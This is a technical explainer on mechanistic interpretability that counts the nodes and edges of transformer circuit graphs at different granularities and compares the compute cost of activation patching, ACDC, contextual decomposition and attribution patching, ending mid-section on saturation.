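# Compute cost and pruning of circuit graphs at finer node granularity

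## Background: nodes, edges and how their importance is measured

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph in which the nodes are pieces of the network and the edges are the routes by which one piece influences another. The idea is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

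A node can be a whole block of the network, a single unit inside that block, or that unit at a single word of the input. Using smaller nodes means there are more of them, so it takes more computation to find out which ones matter. Most of that computation comes from running the network repeatedly, forwards or backwards. Pruning means deleting nodes and edges until the remaining graph is small enough to study.

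Most of what follows uses subject-verb agreement as its example. The correct verb is "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Circuit researchers often use this task because the rule is easy to state and the right answer is clear.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of length $d_\text{model}$. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, made of several attention heads, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Heads carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, while the MLP block works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

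Neither block replaces the vector it receives; each adds its output to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector after layer $i$ is

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e,$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding, $a^{(i)}$ the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own.

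The input to layer 10 is the sum $e + a^{(1)} + m^{(1)} + \dots + a^{(9)} + m^{(9)}$. It includes the output of the layer 1 MLP as a separate term, so layers 2 to 9 don't need to relay it. A circuit graph therefore starts with an edge from every component to every later component, not just to those in the next layer, with small exceptions. For example, the Pythia models, which are common in this literature, compute attention and MLP in parallel within a layer (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*), so a Pythia head has no edge to the MLP in the same layer. Elhage and colleagues compute the strength of an edge between two layers by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer with the input weights of the later one, and call the product "virtual weights". A normalisation step rescales the sum before each block, which complicates the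 algebra a little.

An attention head computes an attention pattern, which sets how much each earlier position contributes, and determines what information moves between positions. When a model predicts the verb after "The parents", the noun is the last token, so its number is already at the prediction position. After "The parents near the car", only attention can bring the noun's number there, because MLP blocks never mix positions. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, list three jobs for a minimal agreement circuit: recognise the subject's number, transport it to the prediction position, and license the matching verb form. In the model pythia-1b, they found that 18 neurons and one attention head capture the main channel for all three.

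Those neurons are in the MLP blocks. An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer vector (8,192 entries in pythia-1b, against 2,048 in the residual stream), applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down projection, to return to the original length. An MLP neuron is one entry of the longer vector after the nonlinearity. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed column of the down projection to the residual stream, just as each block adds its output.

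Papers use the word "neuron" in different senses, so two papers on "neuron circuits" may be about different objects. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applies "neuron" to any coordinate of an internal vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. The software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) by default scores the MLP at its shorter, $d_\text{model}$-sized output and offers a finer measuring point as an option.

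### Neurons that mix meanings, and dictionaries

A neuron is a convenient node, but it may not represent a single concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions.

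A shortage of neurons can't fully explain mixed neurons, though, because training for next-token prediction can favour them even where superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues show this with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for the first input only, the model predicts that input's token correctly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

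Dictionary methods look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation (zero for most features on any given token), $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of the original activation that the sum doesn't reproduce. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as $d_\text{model}$, and the error was still 1–15% of the variance. They kept it in the graph as a separate "error node" so that the features and the error together equal the original activation exactly, but nobody can interpret an error node.

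A transcoder has nearly the same design and a different target: it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. The difference matters for edges. Between an SAE feature before an MLP and one after it lie thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the link changes from prompt to prompt. Between transcoder features in two different layers, Dunefsky and colleagues show, the contribution at the same token is

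$$z_i \,\left(d_i \cdot e_{i'}\right),$$

the activation of the earlier feature times the dot product of its output direction $d_i$ with the input direction $e_{i'}$ of the later one. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend the idea to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features contribute to the MLP outputs of all subsequent layers. Their graphs have error nodes too, with outgoing edges and no incoming ones: the graph includes the effects of an error and leaves its causes blank.

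### One node and one edge at each granularity

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The definition doesn't specify what the nodes are. That choice is called the granularity, and different choices give quite different circuits for the same behaviour, such as predicting "are" after "The parents near the car". The units below are illustrative.

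| Granularity | One node | One edge |
|---|---|---|
| Component | An attention head, over the whole prompt | From an early MLP block to that head |
| Component at a token position | The same head at "car" only | From the early MLP block at "parents" to the head at "car" |
| MLP neuron at a token position | One neuron at "parents", more active for plural nouns | From that neuron to the head at "car" |
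| Dictionary feature at a token position | A "plural subject" feature at "parents" | From that feature to a "plural verb" feature at "car" |

Marks and colleagues did find features of both kinds in the small model Pythia-70M. Some detect the number of the subject, and others promote a singular or plural verb form. The bottom row has no attention head because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed at its value on the prompt, which makes heads part of the edges. A finer graph can therefore leave out parts of the coarse graph as well as add detail. Their graphs show that number information moved from "parents" to "car", but not why the head attended to "parents".

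### Patching a node

Activation patching measures importance using a metric, which is a number that represents the behaviour, and two inputs. For agreement, Arora and colleagues use the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one as the metric. The clean input is "The parents", and the corrupted input is "The parent", which differs only in the property under study.

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and save its activations.
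2. Run it on the clean input, but overwrite one node with its saved value.
3. Compare the metric with that of an ordinary clean run.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, write the result for node $n$ as

$$I(n) = m\big(x_\text{clean} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_\text{corr}))\big) - m(x_\text{clean})$$

and average it over many pairs of inputs. With made-up numbers: suppose "are" leads "is" by 3 on the clean input and trails it by 2 on the corrupted one. If patching a head brings the lead down to 1, the effect is −2, or 40% of the full swing of 5.

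The contrast between the inputs determines which nodes the test can detect. Swapping "parents" for "parent" finds nodes that carry grammatical number but misses nodes that only indicate that a verb should come next, since those have the same value on both inputs.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use logic gates to explain why the direction of patching also matters. If a behaviour needs either component A or component B, corrupting just one has no effect because the other still works, so both look useless. Patching clean values into a corrupted run ("denoising") finds them both. If the behaviour needs both A and B, corrupting either one reveals its role, but denoising just one does not. Real models contain redundancy of the either-or kind. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like "When Mary and John went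 to the store, John gave a drink to". When they knocked out every head that normally copies the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over.

Patching one node at a time never changes two nodes together, so it cannot reveal an effect that exists only when both change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this limitation for an idealised case where affine maps connect the sites. In that case, single-site patching cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of a class of cubic interactions when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. These percentages describe possible interactions, and how many of them real models use is a separate question. Still, the number of combinations grows with the number of nodes, which is a problem for finer graphs.

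Ablation does not require a matched partner for each input. Zero ablation sets a node to 0, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the node's average value. Mean ablation replaces the node with its average over a dataset. If the dataset has equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, a neuron that encodes grammatical number is set to a value between its typical singular and plural values. This removes the information about grammatical number but preserves anything constant across the dataset.

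### Direct, indirect and total effects

Patching a node measures its total effect, part of which may be direct. Each component has its own term in the final residual stream. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the direct effect by swapping only that term before the last normalisation step and leaving all later layers unchanged. The indirect effect, which passes through later components, is the total effect minus the direct effect. For example, a neuron at "parents" in "The parents near the car" has no direct effect on the verb, because the model predicts the verb from the residual stream at "car". The neuron can affect the verb only through attention heads.

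Papers use "total effect" and "indirect effect" in different ways. The terms come from causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought to neurons in language models. In that tradition, the cause is the change to the input, and the neuron is a mediator. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) define the total effect as the relative change in the verbs' probability ratio from swapping the subject's number. A neuron's "natural indirect effect" is the change when the input stays the same and only that neuron takes the value it would have under the swapped input. This is ordinary activation patching, and Marks and colleagues later use "indirect effect" in the same sense. Kramár and colleagues call it the total effect of the node.

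*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) proves that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In a linear system, this reduces to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but in a transformer that sum only approximates the total effect.

Path patching is a narrower intervention for edges. It changes what a single later node receives from an earlier node and leaves the earlier node's other outgoing routes unchanged. Which paths count as direct depends on the granularity. Wang and colleagues used only attention heads as nodes, so they counted a path from one head to another through an MLP block as direct. If the MLP neurons are also nodes, that path is no longer direct, because it passes through another node.

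### Scoring a whole circuit

Individually important nodes need not add up to a working mechanism, so researchers also test the circuit as a unit. Let $m(C)$ be the average metric when they mean-ablate everything outside the circuit $C$, $m(M)$ the metric of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the metric with every node ablated. Let $\bar{C}$ be everything outside the circuit. Then, in the form that Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues share,

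$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Low completeness is good because it measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit. Suppose the full model scores 4.5, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.9 and the model without the circuit 0.9. Faithfulness is then 3.4/4 = 0.85 and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out nodes that push towards the wrong answer.

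Both numbers are necessary because a model can contain backup circuits. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which suffices for the task. Each circuit alone has perfect faithfulness, but if it is ablated the other still performs the task, so its completeness is also 1, the worst value one would expect. Wang and colleagues used a much stricter definition of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike to the removal of any subset of the circuit's nodes. They tested only a sample of subsets because the number of subsets is exponential. The 26-head circuit did well on random subsets, but a greedy search found subsets on which the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference. The single-number version takes less compute but is easier to pass.

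These scores don't determine which granularity to use. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once with whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes and once with MLP neurons. The component circuits were not specific to their tasks, since ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. The neuron circuits were task-specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. The neuron graphs also had roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many nodes, and plain activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each node. A finer graph can separate mechanisms that a coarse one lumps together, but it can take more compute to build and has to be pruned before anyone can read it.

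## Count the nodes and edges and price direct tests

The simplest test of a node or an edge takes one run of the model, so testing each one directly takes as many runs as there are nodes or edges to test. The layer sizes determine these counts. The usual example is GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block.

### The component graph of GPT-2 small

With whole components as nodes, the graph of GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks, an input node for the token embeddings and an output node for the logits, for a total of 158 nodes.

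Circuit researchers often split the input of each attention head into three when they define edges. A head multiplies its input by three different matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at one position and the key at another sets the attention weight between the two positions, and the value is the content the head moves. An earlier component may affect the value but not the query, so the graph has three edges from that component to the head, one for each input.

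1. **Edges into heads.** Before layer $l$, the residual stream is a sum of $1 + 13(l-1)$ terms: the embedding, plus 12 heads and one MLP block for each earlier layer. Each layer has $12 \times 3 = 36$ head inputs, and every one of them receives all the terms. Over 12 layers this gives $36 \times (12 + 13 \times 66) = 31{,}320$ edges, where 66 is $0 + 1 + \dots + 11$.
2. **Edges into MLP blocks.** An MLP block also receives the 12 heads of its own layer, which brings its incoming edges to $13l$. The sum is $13 \times 78 = 1{,}014$.
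3. **Edges into the output.** The embedding and all 156 components feed the output node, for another 157.

The total is 32,491 edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives 32,923 for the same model, which is 432 more. That is three for each of the model's 144 heads, so their software probably also counts a link from each query, key and value to its own head. A smaller model in the same paper supports this guess. It has two layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks, so the rules above give 257 edges. Adding three links for each of its 16 heads gives 305, the number the paper reports.

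Without the split into queries, keys and values, the graph has 11,611 edges. A circuit is usually a small part of either graph. Conmy and colleagues listed the edges of the 26-head name-prediction circuit found by Wang and colleagues and counted 1,041, about 3% of the edges in the graph with the split.

### Neurons and token positions

Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so the model has $12 \times 3{,}072 = 36{,}864$. Because of the residual stream, any two neurons in different layers share an edge. There are 66 pairs of layers, which gives

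$$66 \times 3{,}072^2 \approx 6.2 \times 10^8$$

edges. Keeping the attention heads in the graph as well adds only about 10 million more. The step from components to neurons multiplies the nodes by about 230 and the edges by about 19,000.

So far a neuron has been one node for the whole prompt. If each token position gets its own copy, a 15-token prompt (roughly the length of the sentence about Mary and John) has $15 \times 36{,}864 = 552{,}960$ neuron nodes. Information never flows to an earlier position, so only $15 \times 16 / 2 = 120$ of the $15^2 = 225$ position pairs can be connected. That gives $120 \times 6.2 \times 10^8 \approx 7.5 \times 10^{10}$ neuron pairs.

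How many of these are edges depends on how the graph treats attention heads. Only 15 of the 120 position pairs join a position to itself. In the other 105, one neuron can reach the other only through attention. If heads are nodes, those connections take two or more steps, which leaves about $9.3 \times 10^9$ direct neuron-to-neuron edges. If the attention pattern is frozen and the heads become part of the edges, as in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, all $7.5 \times 10^{10}$ are edges.

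Some nodes need no test. When the metric depends only on the prediction at the last token, last-layer neurons at other positions can't affect it, because no attention block follows them. In the 15-token example, this removes 43,008 nodes, or about 8%.

Splitting components by position also makes the graph much larger. Suppose a head at one position takes its query from that position, and its keys and values from that position and all earlier ones. The 32,491 edges then become about 2.7 million on a 15-token prompt.

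In a deep model with $n$ neuron nodes, the number of edges is a little under $n^2/2$ if each neuron is one node for the whole prompt, and about $n^2/4$ if each neuron has a separate node at every position. The extra factor of a half arises because information flows between positions in only one direction.

Current open models are larger. Li and Subramani count 234 components in Gemma-2-2B (26 layers of eight heads and one MLP block) and 239,616 MLP neurons. The arithmetic above gives about $2.8 \times 10^{10}$ pairs of neurons across layers. Kramár and colleagues count $2.7 \times 10^9$ neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The approximation gives around $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ edges between these nodes.

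### Possible features and active features

Whoever trains a dictionary chooses how many features it has, whereas the number of neurons is set by the model's design. For Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani used a public set of SAEs with one dictionary for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. With 16,384 features per dictionary, the set has 425,984 in total. A wider version, with 65,536 per dictionary, has 1,703,936, about seven times the number of MLP neurons.

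The position of the dictionary determines which layers share direct edges. An SAE on the residual stream encodes the whole running sum, so any route from layer 3 to layer 9 passes through the dictionaries in between, and only neighbouring layers have direct edges. Gemma-2-2B has 25 such pairs of layers, which gives $25 \times 16{,}384^2 \approx 6.7 \times 10^9$ possible edges with the narrower dictionaries. The wider ones have four times as many features, so they give sixteen times as many possible edges, or $1.1 \times 10^{11}$. Transcoders add to the residual stream as MLP blocks do, without replacing it, so all 325 pairs of layers can have direct edges. At 16,384 features per layer, that gives about $8.7 \times 10^{10}$ possible edges.

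Studying one prompt doesn't require building that graph, because features that are zero on the prompt contribute nothing. Li and Subramani picked dictionaries with an average of about 100 active features per token. At one position, that gives 2,600 active features across the 26 layers and $25 \times 100^2 = 250{,}000$ edges between them, about 1/27,000 of the possible number. If the wider dictionaries also had 100 active features per token, the active graph would be no larger, even though the number of possible edges grows with the square of the dictionary's width.

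Leaving out inactive nodes shrinks a graph of MLP neurons much less than a graph of features, because the nonlinearities in these models rarely output exactly zero. But each prompt activates a different set of features, so each prompt needs its own feature graph.

Longer prompts activate more features. Across six tasks, Li and Subramani found that about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example had a nonzero importance score, or 2.5% to 7.3% of the narrower dictionaries. This count differs slightly from the number of active features because it excludes active features with the same value on the clean and corrupted inputs, and includes features active only on the corrupted input. If that many features were spread evenly over the layers, they would have between 4 million and 36 million edges, even with positions merged.

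Attribution graphs are of a similar size. Ameisen and colleagues include only active features and still get millions of edges for short prompts. Just 1,415 nodes form a million pairs. Restricting the graph to active features makes it possible to compute but leaves it far too large to read.

### Quadratic edges and exponential paths

The number of edges grows quadratically with the number of nodes, although some papers describe this growth as exponential. An edge is a pair of nodes, so $n$ nodes can't have more than $n(n-1)/2$ edges, or a small multiple of that if heads have three inputs. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) says in its introduction that models contain "exponentially more edges than nodes", but later describes the growth as quadratic.

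The number of paths, unlike the number of edges, grows exponentially with depth. In the component graph of GPT-2 small with one input per head, suppose $P$ paths lead from the embedding into the residual stream before some layer. Each of the 12 heads extends every path, bringing the total to $13P$. The MLP block then extends all of those, doubling the total to $26P$. After 12 layers there are $26^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16}$ paths from input to output, in a graph with 11,611 edges. With 24 layers, the number of edges would increase about fourfold, to 47,557, while the number of paths would be squared, to about $9 \times 10^{33}$.

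A method whose compute grows quadratically can be feasible for components but not for neurons, and a constant-factor saving only slightly increases the size of graph it can handle. Listing every path is infeasible even in the coarse graph.

### One forward pass per test

Activation patching takes two initial forward passes, one for each input, and then one more for every node under test. For $N$ pairs of prompts and $n$ nodes, the bill is

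$$N\,(n + 2)$$

forward passes. Testing edges one at a time follows the same formula, with the number of edges in place of $n$.

Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples per task. At that size, patching every component of Gemma-2-2B would take about 234,000 passes per task, and patching every neuron would take about 240 million. They used gradient approximations instead. For Chinchilla, computing importance scores on a single pair of prompts would take 2.7 billion passes of 1,024 tokens each, or 2.8 trillion tokens in total, which is the scale of a pretraining corpus. Kramár and colleagues note that averaging over many pairs multiplies the number of passes again.

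Patching a node in layer 8 changes nothing in layers 1 to 7, so their activations can come from memory. This cuts the arithmetic roughly in half on average across layers. Running many patched copies of the prompt in parallel on a graphics processor uses the hardware better but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Neither method changes how the required compute grows.

Patching every edge directly soon becomes impractical as models grow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, did this for a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation. They left out the same experiment on GPT-2 small because it required too much compute, even with whole components as nodes. Avoiding this computation is the main reason to use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients.

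### ACDC: a greedy search over edges

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), also tests edges one at a time. Unlike plain patching, it deletes unimportant edges as it goes, so it tests each edge in a partly pruned graph. It measures the effect of removing an edge by the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the pruned graph's, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

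1. Run the model on the clean prompts and save its output probabilities. Run it on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Sort the nodes from output to input, and start at the output node with the full graph.
3. Pick one edge into the current node. Replace the value that passes along this edge with its corrupted value, run the model, and compute the KL divergence.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$ since the last accepted graph, delete the edge permanently, which means that it carries its corrupted value from now on. Otherwise restore it.
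5. After the last incoming edge, move to the next node, and repeat until no nodes remain.

Suppose $\tau = 0.05$ and the divergence is 0.20. Removing one edge would raise it by 0.03 to 0.23, so the pruning step removes that edge. Removing the next would raise it by 0.08 to 0.31, so that edge stays. The threshold applies to each step, not to the total, so twenty deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.03 would all pass and together add 0.6. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which introduced CircuitKIT, describes the rule as keeping the metric within a tolerance of its full-model value. That would be stricter than the rule in the original pseudocode.

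Patching edges one at a time misses redundancy, where either of two edges would be enough. ACDC helps with this by deleting edges as it goes. It deletes the first redundant edge it tests because the second still works, then keeps the second because it is now needed. The order of testing therefore determines which edge remains. Conmy and colleagues test edges from later layers first, and they report one task on which the order changed the result.

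#### How many passes ACDC takes

Later papers disagree about how many passes direct testing takes. Seth and colleagues give one forward pass per candidate edge. Haider and colleagues give $O(n^2)$ passes for $n$ edges. Syed and colleagues write that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes, even though Conmy is also an author of that paper.

The original pseudocode shows that Seth and colleagues are right. It loops over the nodes and, within that loop, over each node's incoming edges, so it visits every edge exactly once. Each visit needs only one new evaluation because the divergence of the current graph is already known from an earlier step. For GPT-2 small, that makes 32,491 passes per prompt, plus the two at the start. The $O(n^2)$ is right if $n$ is the number of nodes. Exponential growth would come from trying all $2^{32{,}491}$ possible subgraphs, which greedy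 search is designed to avoid.

The actual number of tests can be lower. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output, so its incoming edges need no tests. A high threshold disconnects many nodes early and shortens the run.

The paper's running times are consistent with this. With 50 prompts and one input per head, a run on the name-prediction task took 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Some of the larger runs, which kept more than 10% of the edges, took several hours.

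#### What the same method would cost for neurons

The 8-minute run involved at most 11,611 tests, so each test on the 50 prompts took at least 0.04 seconds. At that speed, patching the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small one by one would take about 25 minutes, or a little over six hours if each of 15 positions were tested separately. Testing every edge between neurons would take about 300 days, or close to a century with separate positions. These rough figures assume that testing a neuron takes no longer than testing a component. Still, direct tests are realistic for neurons in a model of this size, but infeasible for all the edges between them.

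Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on individual neurons, but only in tiny transformers that a compiler had built from a known program. There it recovered the program's graph perfectly. In their work on the model that completes Python documentation, they merged all token positions because keeping them separate would have made the experiments much slower. As a result, ACDC could not distinguish two functions that one head performs at different positions.

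Exact tests don't guarantee an accurate circuit, either. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's edges with circuits that researchers had found by hand, using a score (the area under the ROC curve) that is 1 for a perfect ranking of edges and 0.5 for a random one. With the KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 on name prediction and 0.85 on a task about completing a range of years. With each task's own metric, such as the logit difference, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46. Conmy and colleagues point out that the handmade circuits are an imperfect standard, but it is hard to attribute a score below chance to that alone. The number of passes was of the same order in both cases, so the metric needs careful choice even when edges are tested directly.

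### Contextual decomposition: paying per node

A cheaper option is to give up on testing edges. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split an activation into two parts and follow both forwards through the network. For a head $s$ with activation $a(s)$ and average activation $\mu(s)$ over a reference dataset, the starting split is

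$$\beta_s = a(s) - \mu(s), \qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s).$$

The "relevant" part $\beta$ is whatever is special about this prompt, and the "irrelevant" part $\gamma$ is the rest. Each later operation has a rule for splitting its output in the same way. A matrix multiplication acts on the two parts separately. In an attention head, the product of the query's relevant part and the key's relevant part counts as relevant, and all other terms go to $\gamma$. For a later node $t$ inside the network, the relevance of $s$ to $t$ is the sum of the absolute values in $\beta_t$ divided by the same sum for $\gamma_t$.

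The search works backwards from the output. It scores every earlier head by its relevance to the output and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It then repeats the process with those heads as the targets, scoring the heads before them. Between rounds, it removes any head whose deletion improves the circuit's performance. It stops when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or no longer improves.

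According to Hsu and colleagues' own analysis, one decomposition takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass, and often less, because the results for layers before $s$ can be read from memory. Total compute grows linearly with the number of nodes and the number of prompts. Memory use stays below three times that of a normal pass. One sweep over the heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 decompositions per prompt, or 2,160 with 15 positions treated separately, and a full search takes a few sweeps plus the removal tests.

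This method takes one pass per node, as ordinary activation patching does. Unlike patching, it can target any node in the network, so repeated sweeps give some idea of which heads feed which. The result is still a set of nodes, and it doesn't show whether one head influences another directly through the residual stream or indirectly through a third head.

Hsu and colleagues report running times of seconds where ACDC often took hours, and an average score of 0.97, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, for recovering the heads in three handmade circuits. The linear cost applies to neurons as well, but they tested only attention heads, so their experiments don't show whether the scores would be as accurate for neurons. They also describe the method as free of approximations. This is true in that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ always add up to the real activation, but assigning the mixed terms to $\gamma$ is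 a convention, so a high relevance score doesn't measure what would happen if someone changed the node.

The linear growth makes it practical to treat heads separately at each position, which Hsu and colleagues consider impractical with ACDC. The neurons of a large model are still too numerous, because a method that runs one pass per node would need 2.7 billion passes per prompt for Chinchilla.

### Sizes and costs side by side

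The table shows the compute needed for direct testing on 50 pairs of prompts, the same number as in the 8-minute ACDC run. A dagger (†) marks a node or edge count derived from the layer sizes or from the approximations above. The other node and edge counts come from Li and Subramani and from Kramár and colleagues. All the pass counts are derived, and they exclude the two initial runs per pair and any tests of the input and output nodes. Each unit is one node for the whole prompt unless the row mentions positions. Neuron rows exclude the heads.

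| Granularity | Nodes | Edges | Passes to test every node | Passes to test every edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, components | 158† | 32,491† | 7,800 | $1.6 \times 10^6$ |
| GPT-2 small, components at 15 positions | 2,356† | $2.7 \times 10^6$† | 117,000 | $1.3 \times 10^8$ |
| GPT-2 small, neurons | 36,864† | $6.2 \times 10^8$† | $1.8 \times 10^6$ | $3.1 \times 10^{10}$ |
| GPT-2 small, neurons at 15 positions, heads folded into edges | 552,960† | $7.5 \times 10^{10}$† | $2.8 \times 10^7$ | $3.7 \times 10^{12}$ |
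| Gemma-2-2B, components, one input per head | 234 | 27,002† | 11,700 | $1.4 \times 10^6$ |
| Gemma-2-2B, neurons | 239,616 | $2.8 \times 10^{10}$† | $1.2 \times 10^7$ | $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Gemma-2-2B, all SAE features (16,384 per layer) | 425,984 | $6.7 \times 10^9$† | $2.1 \times 10^7$ | $3.4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Gemma-2-2B, SAE features with a nonzero score on one example | 10,700–31,100 | $4 \times 10^6$ to $3.6 \times 10^7$† | $5 \times 10^5$ to $1.6 \times 10^6$ | $2 \times 10^8$ to $1.8 \times 10^9$ |
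| Chinchilla 70B, neurons at 1,024 positions, heads folded into edges | $2.7 \times 10^9$ | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$† | $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ | $9 \times 10^{19}$ |

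## Score the nodes with gradients

Patching every neuron in GPT-2 small takes 36,866 forward passes for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the same effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. It predicts the effect of changing a node from the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with the node's value, so the model doesn't have to be rerun for each node. The prediction is exact only where the metric depends linearly on the node. Most of the work since has tried to find and correct the errors that occur where the dependence is nonlinear.

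### Attribution patching

For a small enough change in a node's value, the metric moves in proportion to the change. AtP assumes that this holds all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one. A first-order Taylor expansion of the patching effect $I(n)$ gives

$$\hat{I}_\text{AtP}(n) = \big(n(x_\text{corr}) - n(x_\text{clean})\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\right|_{x_\text{clean}}.$$

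Suppose a neuron at "parents" has an activation of 2.0 on the clean input and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the lead of "are" over "is" rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. Its score is $(0.5 - 2.0) \times 0.4 = -0.6$, so AtP predicts that patching this neuron would cut the lead by 0.6.

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and save every activation.
2. Run it on the clean input and save every activation again.
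3. Run one backward pass from the metric on the clean input.
4. For each node, multiply the difference between its two activations by its gradient.

The saving comes from the backward pass, which computes the metric's gradient with respect to every intermediate value in the model. It starts at the metric and works back to the embeddings, using the chain rule to turn the gradient for each operation's output into the gradient for its inputs. One pass is enough because the metric is a single number.

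Dividing the model more finely therefore adds very little work. If $g$ is the gradient at an MLP block's output, the gradient for a neuron that writes the column $w$ is the dot product $g \cdot w$. For a dictionary feature with direction $v$, it is $g \cdot v$, as Marks and colleagues note. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so scoring all 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla takes about as much arithmetic as four forward passes, plus the multiplications.

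Even without approximation error, the scores depend partly on how effects are averaged over prompts. Kramár and colleagues average absolute values because many nodes have positive effects on some prompts and negative effects on others. Marks and colleagues average the signed effects. A node that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half would rank high under the first method and score zero under the second.

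The other choice is whether to measure a neuron before or after its nonlinearity. In an ordinary MLP block, patching at either point has the same effect, since the value before the nonlinearity determines the value after it. The gradient estimates differ, though, because estimating from before the nonlinearity also requires approximating the nonlinearity as a straight line. Kramár and colleagues measure neurons after the nonlinearity for this reason.

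### Saturation

The gradient describes the metric only near the clean value. If the metric is flat there and steep further on, AtP scores an important node close to zero.

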